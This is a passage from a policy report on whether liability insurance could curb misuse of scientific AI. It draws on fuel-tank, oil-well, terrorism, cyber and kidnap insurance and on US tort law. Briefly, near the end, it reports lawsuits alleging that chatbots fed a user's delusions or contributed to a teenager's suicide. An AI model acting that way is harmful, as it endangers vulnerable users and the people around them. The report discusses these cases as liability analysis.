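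About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout, which took old tanks out of service faster than similar stations in Illinois. The rest came from closures. The Michigan stations that closed had leaked more, although Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois.

Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the test in the nine states that later closed their funds. A separate study by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther found fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, according to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015). The study used statewide totals, so it could not show which stations had changed.

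Michigan's tank owners had cover both before and after 1995, so the study compares risk-based premiums with flat fees rather than insurance with no insurance. This makes it particularly relevant to the Price-Anderson pool, which also charges a flat rate. Michigan's experience suggests that a flat charge misses a chance to prevent harm, at least where an insurer can easily observe what makes one operator riskier than another.

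The state funds also often paid owners who did not meet the technical standards, though they were supposed to cover only those who did. William Foskett, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, explained that making sure there was money for clean-ups was "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". An AI pool that exists to compensate victims would probably face the same pressure to pay for a careless member.

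### Bonds for Texas drillers

An oil or gas well that no longer produces can leak brine and oil into groundwater unless somebody plugs it with cement. Plugging costs thousands of dollars, and a small company can avoid the expense by going out of business. The state then has to plug the well, which is known as an orphan well.

Texas introduced a bond requirement in 1991 but let companies with four years of good compliance pay a $100 annual fee instead. Companies chose the fee in about three-quarters of licence renewals. A 2001 law removed the fee option, and from March 2002 every company needed a bond by its next annual renewal.

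A company could post $2 for every foot of well depth, which was the regulator's estimate of the plugging cost. It could also buy a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, or $250,000 for more. Almost all bonded companies paid a surety or a bank to guarantee the money. A safe company usually paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond each year, and a risky one could pay 10% to 15% or more. For a $25,000 bond, the owner of five wells might pay $250 to $625 a year with a good record and sound finances, but $2,500 or more without them.

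Boomhower (2019) studied the effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. The evidence on companies leaving the industry is unusually strong because it was close to random which companies had to comply first. This depended on a company's renewal month, which was set by when it had first applied for a licence. Among companies that had been producing since before 1997, 14.9% left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.2% the year before and 5.5% the year after, according to the article's online appendix. The rate was 28.3% in the smallest fifth of companies and 7.1% in the largest fifth, where it had barely changed from the year before. Louisiana, which did not change its rules, had no similar jump.

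In the 2015 version of his study, Boomhower found that the companies that left had broken water protection rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. About 22% of the companies that left faced plugging costs of more than twice their annual revenue, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed.

Small companies may leave an industry after any costly new rule. Lange and Redlinger (2018) found no measurable effect of stricter oil and gas regulations on the overall pace of drilling, but smaller operators cut production and left. In Texas, the companies that left included many of those most likely to leave environmental damage behind.

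Orphan wells also became much rarer. Companies that closed before the rule took full effect left about 16 orphan wells a month between them, and those that closed afterwards left about three. Violations of the water rules fell by roughly a quarter. *Risky business* (2019), a research summary from the American Economic Association, says the fall was among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. Shavell's theory predicts this pattern, because the large companies could already have paid for the damage.

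These environmental results are less certain than the exit results, because they mostly compare Texas before and after the law. The weakest results are those for blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well. Blowouts per drilling rig fell by 66%, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in Louisiana. The drop began when the legislature passed the law in June 2001, nine months before any company had to comply. Boomhower suggests that companies improved early to get a better price on their bonds.

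That may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. From 1990 to 2001, the small producers that together pumped a fifth of the state's oil and gas had about 40% of its blowouts. Preventing all of those would have cut the total by only about 40%. Unless the bond also made large drillers more careful, something else probably helped.

The bonds were also small compared with the harm they were meant to cover. By the regulator's estimate, plugging 99 wells of average depth would have cost about $650,000, but a $50,000 blanket bond covered them all. A bad blowout can cost tens of millions. Other states had similar gaps. Shih, Muehlenbachs and colleagues found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that required bonds were too low to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of the 13 states they examined. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*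 describes companies that go bankrupt rather than plug their wells, because they see little reason to do the work to recover such a small bond.

Some of the improvement in Texas may have been temporary. Companies that left passed about 88% of their leases to other operators. Boomhower found that most of the production moved to larger companies with better records. But *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) reports that oil and gas wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged later, and that low-value wells tend to go to low-value companies. The bond requirement had clearly reduced the number of new orphan wells, but The Texas Tribune (May 2025) reported that the state still had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed.

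### Companies that arrange to owe less

A company can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work to a business with little to lose. The findings on small firms that Boyd cited come from *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990), a study of harms that appear long after exposure, such as occupational diseases. The delay gives a company time to hand the hazardous task to a separate firm, which may have closed by the time workers fall ill.

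The evidence that this caused the growth in small firms is suggestive but weaker than the evidence from Texas, because the study compared different industries, which may have changed for other reasons. Higher liability can also attract new small firms through ordinary competition, even if none of them plans to avoid paying a claim.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared American states with different liability laws and found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of pollution releases. This supports the claim that companies respond to liability, but the effect varied with firm size. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability by their limited assets, may have specialised in riskier work, though their number had not necessarily grown. So there is better evidence that limited assets weaken the effect of liability than that companies split up to avoid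 liability.

Akey and Appel (2021) had a cleaner test in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. American appeals courts had long disagreed about when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. Some held parents liable simply because they controlled the subsidiary, as FindLaw explains. The Supreme Court settled the question in favour of parents in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The decision gave new protection to parent companies in regions where the courts had been tougher, and changed much less elsewhere.

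Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to the others, because they invested less in pollution control rather than because they produced more. Akey and Appel found that the less solvent subsidiaries drove the increase, which makes sense, because a parent gains little from this protection if the subsidiary can pay for its own clean-up.

This result is most relevant to liability caps. Like a cap, the ruling limited what a company could lose without reducing the harm it could cause, and the companies it protected took less care. The size of the effect is harder to apply to scientific AI. Environmental regulators were still limiting toxic emissions, which may have kept the increase small, so a cap could have a larger effect on precautions that no regulator checks. The effect could also be smaller if a company fears that a disaster would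 damage its reputation, which routine yearly emissions seldom do.

The study also matters for who should hold an AI licence. A large technology company could put its scientific AI system in a subsidiary with few assets. Chemical companies seem to do something similar. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes research on 7,400 businesses owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. That research did not test a rule change, and companies create subsidiaries for many reasons. But if the licensed subsidiary had to carry its own insurance, the parent could not avoid the insured part of the cost by keeping its money elsewhere.

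Medical malpractice law tests liability caps more directly, because many American states limit part of the damages an injured patient can recover. Researchers disagree about whether these caps made patients less safe. Even a clear answer would be an imperfect guide to AI, because doctors usually have insurance against these claims. A cap therefore mostly reduces what their insurers pay, whereas a cap on an AI operator could protect the operator's own assets.

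### From common leaks to rare disasters

Misuse of scientific AI differs from all these harms in ways that affect both the insurer and anyone trying to measure its success.

| | How often the harm happens | Immediate cause | What the price of cover reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fuel tanks | 6.5 leaks a year per 100 stations before the switch | Mostly corrosion | Tank age, material and past leaks |
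| Texas orphan wells | About 16 a month before the rule | The driller's failure to plug | The driller's finances and safety record |
| Chemical emissions | Every year | The subsidiary's own operations | Not applicable, since the change was to liability |
| Serious misuse of scientific AI | Rarely, at an unknown rate | A customer or thief | Not yet known |

Researchers could measure Michigan's improvement because leaks were common. To have a good chance of detecting a 20% fall, researchers need to observe about 350 events under the old rule and then watch for equally long under the new one. Michigan's stations had that many leaks in about three months. If five AI operators each had a 1% yearly chance of enabling a disaster, 350 disasters would take 7,000 years, so researchers could not show from disasters alone that insurance had made scientific AI safer.

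Michigan's insurers could charge a station more before it leaked, based on the age and material of its tanks, because thousands of leaks elsewhere had shown that old steel corrodes. A study of several hundred Californian sites, cited by Yin and colleagues, found that more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. An AI insurer can check whether an operator verifies its customers and protects its model from theft, but it has no comparable record of how much each precaution reduces the chance of a disaster.

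Data on lesser incidents might partly fill the gap. Boomhower counted rule violations as well as blowouts because violations happened more often and gave some indication of how careful a company was. An AI insurer could count stolen accounts, banned customers who regained access, or dangerous questions that the system answered in tests. These counts would be useful only if they predicted serious misuse. An operator whose premium rose with each reported incident might also look for fewer of them, and AI has no obvious equivalent of the checks that made it risky to hide leaks in Michigan. Digging up a tank exposes contaminated soil, but a successful misuse of an AI system may leave no visible sign at the company.

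AI misuse also differs from tank leaks because an attacker can look for the operator with the weakest controls. Closing a leaky station in Michigan mostly prevented further leaks there, but if insurance drove the most careless AI operator out of business, an attacker could try the next one. The public would still gain if the remaining operators were harder to misuse, but by less than the closed operator's share of past misuse would suggest. For the same reason, a mandate that exempted even one widely available system could lose much of its value.

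Harm involving AI is also harder to trace. A leaking tank has an owner who must report the leak and clean it up, and an orphan well has a last registered operator. After an attack, investigators might not know which AI system the attacker used or whether it helped. That uncertainty weakens the operator's and insurer's incentive to prevent harm.

The Texas evidence on differences in company wealth applies fairly well to AI. The bond had a large effect on small companies and almost none on large ones, so a similar requirement would probably affect AI start-ups most. A liability cap would matter more to a very rich operator, and the pollution study gives some reason to expect that a company will spend less on prevention when it has less to lose.

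## How insurers have handled deliberate harm

Michigan's insurers could price the risk of leaking tanks because corrosion follows a pattern. Misuse of scientific AI, by contrast, is a deliberate act by someone the operator does not control, who will try whatever seems likely to work. Insurers already sell cover against terrorism, hacking and kidnapping, and their premiums, exclusions and requirements are the best available evidence of how they might treat misuse.

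### Why intent makes a risk harder to price

Insurers learn from past claims, but attackers change their methods once their targets block the old ones. A claims record can therefore describe attacks that no longer happen.

A precaution can also look more valuable than it is, because attackers can turn to a less careful operator. Suppose two AI operators each have a 1% yearly chance that someone misuses their system to cause $16 billion of harm. One tightens its customer checks, which halves its risk, but some attackers move to its competitor, whose risk rises to 1.4%. A fair yearly premium falls by $80 million for the careful operator and rises by $64 million for the other. Total expected harm falls by only $16 million a year, a fifth of the careful operator's discount. An insurer that covered both operators would have reason to reward precautions that stop attackers over those that divert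 them.

Losses from attacks often arrive together. An insurer with 100 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100 million claim, pays $100 million in an average year. If the claims are independent, $400 million covers them in 99.7% of years. If a single flaw exposes all 100 customers to the same attacker, the average stays the same, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion. Holding capital for that year is expensive, so insurers tend to charge well above the expected loss, limit the cover or refuse to sell it.

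Insurance can attract attackers. *Third-Party Moral Hazard and the Problem of Insurance Externalities* (Parchomovsky and Siegelman, 2022) uses the term "third-party moral hazard" for losses or claims that people outside the insurance contract create because the insurance exists. UConn School of Law (2021) illustrates the idea with kidnap cover. An insured executive may take fewer precautions, which is ordinary moral hazard, but the policy also makes the executive more profitable to kidnap. A deductible might make the executive more careful but would not deter the kidnapper.

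This problem is probably smaller for an AI operator's liability insurance, because a terrorist who wants to kill people gains nothing when an insurer compensates the victims. But an extortionist who stole a copy of the model could demand money for not releasing it, and would ask for more if they knew the operator was insured. Insurance may also lead outsiders to reduce the risk. Baharad (2025), in *Deterrence by Insurance*, analyses cases where third parties act to offset the carelessness they expect from insured people. For example, a cloud provider might guard an insured operator's model more closely.

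### Sabotage and terrorism at reactors

American nuclear liability policies have no terrorism exclusion, as Arceneaux and colleagues explain. The primary layer would pay for an attack on a plant as it would for an accident. The industry pool follows the same terms, so every operator could owe a retrospective premium after a terrorist attack on another company's reactor.

American Nuclear Insurers can offer this cover because the federal government reinsures it under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). Taxpayers therefore still back part of the primary layer when the cause is terrorism.

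Several insurers left the nuclear pool after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they feared terrorism at reactors. Until Congress passed TRIA, the remaining members replaced the separate limits for each site with a single terrorism limit for the whole industry. Arceneaux and colleagues expect insurers to do so again if the federal programme ends. If the shared limit were $500 million and terrorists attacked two plants, the insurers would owe $500 million in total instead of $1 billion. Retrospective premiums would probably have to cover the difference, so other operators would pay more.

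The published premiums do not show a separate charge for terrorism. The industry's total premiums rose from $35.1 million in 2001 to $71.8 million in 2003, partly because the insurers raised the limit per site from $200 million to $300 million. Premiums per dollar of coverage rose by about 36%. Many kinds of insurance became more expensive in those years, so terrorism may explain only part of the increase.

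The Atomic Energy Act, which contains the Price-Anderson provisions, excludes claims "arising out of an act of war" from the public liability that operators must cover. If a foreign government sabotaged a plant without declaring war, victims' access to the Price-Anderson money might depend on whether a court considered the attack an act of war.

The NRC, rather than the insurers, sets the main security requirements. Operators must have armed guards who can defeat an attack of a specified strength, but they do not have to design a plant to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. This is a sensible division of labour, since a utility can hire guards but cannot provide military defence. An AI law would need a similar line between the thieves an operator must keep out and those only a government could stop.

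Coverage is less certain for stolen material. The standard policy covers nuclear material that is at the plant, that is in transit to or from it, or that has been "discharged or dispersed" without any intent to give up possession. An operator does not intend to give up stolen fuel, but "discharged or dispersed" fits a leak better than a theft. Insurers and victims could therefore disagree about whether the policy covers harm from material that a thief took away and released in a city. To avoid a similar dispute, a policy for scientific AI should state whether it covers harm done with a stolen copy of the model.

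Repeated attacks could exhaust a nuclear policy, because it has one limit for its entire life and each payment reduces what is left. The insurers can choose to restore the limit, and generally have. A thief could use a stolen AI model to cause harm many times, and an insurer might be less willing to restore the limit while the thief still had the copy.

### Terrorism cover after 2001

Before September 2001, standard commercial insurance policies in the United States covered terrorism, according to Hemenway's *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026). Trout writes that insurers typically charged nothing extra for this coverage. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage.

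After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. Afterwards it paid $6.9 million for $150 million, about 276 times as much per dollar of cover. The price rose more than the danger did because insurers had been charging almost nothing for the risk, and then had to price it when they were short of capital and very unsure what would happen next.

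Congress passed TRIA to bring the cover back. The Act requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, but their customers need not buy it, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million, the government shares the cost. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses:

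Treasury's payment = 0.8 × (insured loss − 0.2 × last year's eligible premiums)

The programme is capped at $100 billion of insured losses a year, and neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything beyond that. The Treasury charges no premium in advance, but after an attack it can, and sometimes must, recover some of its money through surcharges on commercial policyholders generally.

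The table applies this formula to an imaginary $16 billion claim for AI misuse that qualified for the programme.

| | Large general insurer | Specialised AI insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible premiums last year | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Deductible | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Insurer's 20% of the rest | $2.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Treasury's payment | $11.2 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Share of the loss the insurer bears | 30% | 20% |

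If the specialised insurer bears only 20% of the loss, a precaution lowers a competitive premium by only about 20% of what it saves. In the earlier example, that was enough to make the firm with $2 billion in assets somewhat more careful, but not the overconfident rich firm, which needed 31%. A free backstop makes cover affordable partly by removing the part of the premium that would have rewarded prevention.

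The rules for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological attacks matter most for scientific AI. An insurer must offer terrorism cover on the same terms as the rest of the policy. If the policy excludes harm from germs or toxic chemicals whatever the cause, the insurer can exclude it for terrorism too, and the Treasury then has no insured loss to share. Workers' compensation is an exception, because state laws generally require insurers to cover employees' injuries from these causes. Unless the law banned such exclusions, an AI operator could therefore hold a large policy with terrorism cover and still have no cover for a biological or chemical attack.

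TRIA also leaves out professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in serving clients. If an insurer classified an AI operator's policy as professional liability, the federal programme would not apply to it.

*Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that no certified attack has ever triggered the federal terrorism insurance programme. The formula for sharing losses is untested, and so is the Treasury's readiness to certify an attack promptly. The Treasury did not certify the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013.

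Current law expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend the programme for seven years, according to APPA, an association of public power utilities. The Senate passed its own seven-year extension on 28 September. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, notes that the two versions differ on key thresholds. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, the House bill would double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million in 2029. It would also set certification deadlines of 30 days to announce a review and another 90 to decide.

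Insurers have had more than twenty years since 2001 to study terrorism, yet much of the market still depends on the TRIA backstop. When TRIA lapsed briefly at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The senator was arguing for renewal, but the filings still suggest that insurers were unwilling to carry the whole risk.

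### A liability cap for anti-terrorism products

In the SAFETY Act of 2002, Congress used a liability cap to address the same threat. The Act protects companies that sell products or services for preventing terrorism or limiting its harm, such as explosives detectors and security screening. Its supporters feared that sellers would keep useful products off the market because one failure during an attack could bankrupt them.

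A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines whether the product works and how much liability insurance the seller should carry. The department cannot require more than private insurers offer at prices that keep the product reasonably affordable. If it approves the product, the seller's liability for one act of terrorism is capped at the required amount of insurance. Claimants cannot recover punitive damages. The department interprets the law to mean that they can sue only the seller, which protects its suppliers and customers.

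The department can also certify a product after a stricter review. Certification gives the seller a defence that normally protects government contractors. A claimant can defeat it only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department, so a certified seller may owe victims nothing.

This arrangement is close to the Price-Anderson bargain but has no industry pool and no promise of help from Congress above the cap. Because the cap equals the required insurance, a fully insured seller has none of its own assets at stake in these claims. Any financial reason to improve the product must come from the seller's premiums, its customers or the department's review. Economic theory predicts that sellers will take less care when the premium is flat, but attacks that test an approved product are too rare to show whether they have.

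MGM Resorts came closest to testing the cap in court. After the mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert in October 2017, the company claimed protection under the Act because a firm that provided security at the event had a certified service. It sued more than 1,000 victims to obtain a ruling, then agreed to settle for up to $800 million before any court decided the question.

A general scientific AI system would probably not qualify, because the Act covers only technology meant for use against terrorism. Software that screens users' questions for signs of weapon-making might be more likely to qualify. An operator could then seek to cap its liability for failures of the safeguard meant to prevent misuse.

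### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, including stolen data, lawsuits and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays). It resembles misuse cover in that an outsider causes the harm but the customer's precautions affect whether the attack succeeds.

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the hope was that insurers would find out which defences worked and give discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but they think this did little to improve companies' security.

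*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) faults the way cyber insurers assess customers. Most rely on long questionnaires, which may show that a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but miss the old accounts where nobody switched it on. Premiums mostly depend on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earns little or no discount. Brokers and customers also push for light assessments, and insurers that require more thorough ones risk losing business to competitors.

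Insurers know little about which defences work against cyberattacks. Their claims files often omit what protection a victim had, because the lawyers who oversee investigations fear that a plaintiff could use the information. For years, companies had no general duty to report attacks other than breaches of personal data.

Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, which showed how poorly insurers had priced cyber risk. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. A company could face a much larger bill even if its security had not changed, so it learned little from the increase about what to improve.

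Insurers have controlled their largest potential losses mainly by restricting cover. Many exclude state-sponsored attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure, and they limit the total cover they sell. Whether an exclusion applies can depend on its wording. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which the US government blamed on the Russian military, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion under its property policies, citing their war exclusions. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck, and the parties later settled. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has since required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks explicitly. Similar wording could leave an AI operator without cover if a foreign intelligence service stole its model.

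Some evidence suggests that the security measures insurers ask about reduce attacks. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched its clients' claims with their answers to a security questionnaire. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident (Marsh McLennan, 2023). A later Marsh study, described in Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, found a difference of only 13% between companies that rehearsed their response to an attack and those that did not.

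These are correlations. A company that secures its servers automatically probably does many other things well, so the sixfold difference likely overstates the value of that one measure. Marsh also relied on companies' own reports, and as a broker it gains when insurance looks useful. More importantly, even if a measure works, insurance may not have caused companies to adopt it. A better test would compare companies whose insurers began to require a measure with similar companies whose insurers did not.

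Security managers say that insurers' questions give them leverage with their boards, according to a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). But the comment concludes that underwriting has changed companies' security less than policymakers expected and still relies on customers' own statements. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry group, calls cyber insurance "potentially powerful, though still under-realised" as a way to improve behaviour.

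The two bodies of evidence are consistent if the defences work but insurers seldom check them. Suppose automatic hardening cuts a company's yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 6% to 1%. A fair premium discount is $500,000 a year, the drop in expected loss. If the insurer relies on a questionnaire, a company that overstates its security gets the discount without hardening its systems. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and notes that it never developed a system for verifying customers' defences.

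Verification should be easier to afford for scientific AI than for cyber insurance. A cyber insurer may have thousands of small customers and cannot send engineers to each, but a handful of AI operators with very large policies could each pay for regular inspections, as nuclear plants do. The inspectors would still need to know which safeguards work against an attacker who adapts.

### Kidnap insurance

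Kidnap insurers face third-party moral hazard directly, because the money they pay goes to the criminal. A generous ransom brings the hostage home quickly but encourages more kidnappings.

Kidnap policies normally reimburse a ransom after the family or employer has paid it. They require the customer to keep the policy secret, and they pay for a specialist adviser who helps bargain slowly. These terms keep kidnappers from knowing how much money is available.

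The economist Anja Shortland argues in *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* that the kidnap insurance market depends on controlling ransoms, because unusually high payments set off kidnapping booms. Every insurer gains if all of them bargain hard, but each would like to settle its own cases fast. Economic theory suggests that resolving this conflict would require a monopoly or government regulation. In practice, Lloyd's is the single source of kidnap cover, although several insurers compete within it. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) summarises Shortland's account of how these insurers share information and follow common rules for negotiation.

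An invented example shows why a concentrated market helps keep ransoms down. Suppose an insurer can end a case early by paying an extra $100,000, which saves it $150,000 in advisers' fees and other costs. The higher ransom also encourages kidnappings that later cost all insurers $400,000. An insurer with a tenth of the market bears $40,000 of that, so paying the extra still saves it $10,000 overall. An insurer with two-thirds of the market bears about $267,000, so it does better by bargaining. During the pandemic, the insurer Hiscox had about two-thirds of the kidnap market, according to Commercial Risk's *K&R market 'caught in a perfect storm'*.

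Kidnap insurers also vary their terms according to danger. London P&I Club's *Kidnap & Ransom* describes cover for ships with standard limits of $5 million and $10 million. Voyages through areas such as the Gulf of Guinea and the Red Sea may carry an extra premium, and owners must meet operational requirements. *Kidnap & Ransom*, by the insurance broker Lockton, reports that ten main London insurers offer $20 million to $50 million each, with some restrictions for Haiti, Ukraine and Russia.

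Somali piracy showed the limits of this control. The average ransom for a hijacked ship rose from a few hundred thousand dollars in the mid-2000s to around $5 million by 2011, even though much of the same London market was involved. A ship and its cargo could be worth far more than the ransom, and each week of delay was costly, so owners had strong reason to settle. Hijackings fell after navies began patrolling the area and ships began carrying armed guards.

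RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* compares kidnap insurance with ransomware insurance and identifies three ways for insurers to act against crime: making it harder or riskier to commit, reducing the victim's losses, and reducing the criminal's income. Cyber insurers have become good at restoring a customer's systems after an attack. If they also help pay ransoms quickly, they reduce the victim's losses but increase the criminal's income.

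If thieves stole an AI operator's model and demanded a ransom, separate insurers would each be tempted to pay. A mutual or a single pool could set one rule on paying and would bear the consequences itself if it broke that rule. Limiting ransoms would not stop an attacker who wants to cause deaths rather than collect money, so insurers would have to rely on making the system harder to exploit.

### Do insurers fail only on surprises?

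In an appendix to his 2025 article, Trout reviews how insurers have handled nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism. He concludes that they price a danger reasonably well when they know it exists, even if they are unsure how likely it is, and fail badly when they have not thought of it. If he is right, insurers will probably price AI misuse fairly well, because people have been warning about it for years.

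The COVID-19 pandemic supports his view. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through fairly well, while many business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

Terrorism fits less well, because even before 2001 American insurers had seen attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Trout himself finds it curious that they hardly reacted. British insurers had withdrawn terrorism cover after Irish Republican Army bombings in London, and their withdrawal led the government to back a special reinsurer in 1993. The size of the 2001 attacks was a surprise, but terrorism was a known danger that American insurers were covering without charging for it.

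Trout points out that cyber insurers paid only 32.4% of their premiums in claims and related costs in 2017, despite two major attacks. By his rule of thumb, a ratio below 40% suggests that insurers charged too much. He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 mostly to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on less secure systems. The pandemic probably added to the losses, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019, before it began. Insurers knew about ransomware but misjudged how quickly criminals would expand its use.

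Profits are also weak evidence that insurers have priced a rare disaster correctly. An insurer that ignored a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year would still have an 82% chance of going twenty years without one. The nuclear insurers' long record is weak evidence for the same reason, and because of policy limits, they would not have to pay for most of the harm if a disaster did happen.

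The frequency and potential size of losses seem to explain insurers' record on deliberate harm better than whether they foresaw the danger. Kidnappings happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, and each one costs a limited amount. Insurers have known for decades that terrorists might use a biological weapon, yet many still exclude the resulting harm.

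## Whether insurers could price the misuse of scientific AI

To price the risk of misuse, an insurer needs to know whether a court would hold the operator liable, how likely and how large the harm is, and whether the operator is more careful than its competitors. It also needs enough capital to pay the claim. Insurers could probably rank operators by how well they guard against misuse. But the policies they now sell cover so little of the possible harm that we could learn little about the risk of a catastrophe from their price.

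### Would the operator owe anything?

A customer who uses a scientific AI system to kill people will rarely be able to pay damages, so the victims' families may sue the operator. American courts have hardly begun to deal with such claims. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) reviewed the law for the research organisation RAND in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. They think developers face significant liability for misuse by others, but that the outcome is very uncertain and may differ markedly between states. They also think a developer increases its exposure if it neglects the industry's best safety practices, such as thorough testing and strong safeguards against misuse.

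The most likely claim is negligence. The families would have to show that the operator owed them reasonable care, that its precautions fell short, and that this failure led to the deaths. The operator would reply that it isn't responsible for what the killer chose to do. Judges often accept that argument, but under an old exception it fails if the defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk of that very crime. For example, a caretaker who hands a stranger the keys to a flat can still be liable if the stranger burgles it.

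AI companies would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen misuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that its most capable models could give malicious actors useful help with dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). A plaintiff's lawyer could use that warning as evidence that the company foresaw the risk.

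Older cases differ on whether a company can be held liable for an attack by someone else. Federal appeals courts refused to hold fertiliser makers liable for the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, which used ammonium nitrate and similar products. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal judge in New York let victims sue the airlines and their security contractors, because hijacking was the danger that airport screening was meant to prevent. Nearly all of these later suits settled without a trial on fault.

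A 2003 New Hampshire case, *Remsburg v. Docusearch*, may be closer to scientific AI. An online investigation firm sold a man the address of a young woman's workplace, and he went there and killed her. The state's supreme court held that someone who sells personal information must take reasonable care not to expose the person it describes to a foreseeable crime. An AI operator is more like this firm than like a fertiliser maker, because it deals with each customer directly and can refuse to answer.

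The operator might also argue that its answers are speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who had relied on the book and poisoned themselves. In 1997 another appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant criminals to use the book. An operator that tries to keep criminals out is in a better position than the manual's publisher. A 1996 law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it probably gives less protection to a company whose own system composes the answer.

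#### Recent rulings and suits

The best-known ruling on a chatbot concerns harm to its user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for some of the claims and declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the judge's reasoning.

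Later suits concern people who never used the system. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. The family of a wounded girl sued the company in Canada. Neither claim involves scientific help with a weapon, but a ruling in either could show how far an AI company's duty to strangers extends.

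The Canadian claim also raises a difficulty for insurers, because an operator that monitors its customers may be held liable for failing to act on what it learns. If courts hold companies liable for ignoring what they noticed but never for failing to look, an operator could reduce its liability by monitoring less, and its insurer would have no reason to object.

Victims will probably do worse if they accuse the operator of aiding the criminal. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales, holding that knowing some dealers sell to traffickers did not amount to taking part. The case arose under a law that shields gun makers from many suits. AI developers have no such shield, but the Court's standard for aiding a crime would probably help them too.

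#### What uncertainty does to the operator's incentive

Even an operator found liable may not have to pay all the damages, because many states divide them by share of fault. In 2005 a New York jury assigned 68% of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the Port Authority, which owned the building, and 32% to the terrorists. The state's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority was immune as a public agency, a defence that a private AI operator would not have.

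What an operator expects to lose if its system causes a disaster is roughly

harm × chance that a court holds it liable × its share of the damages

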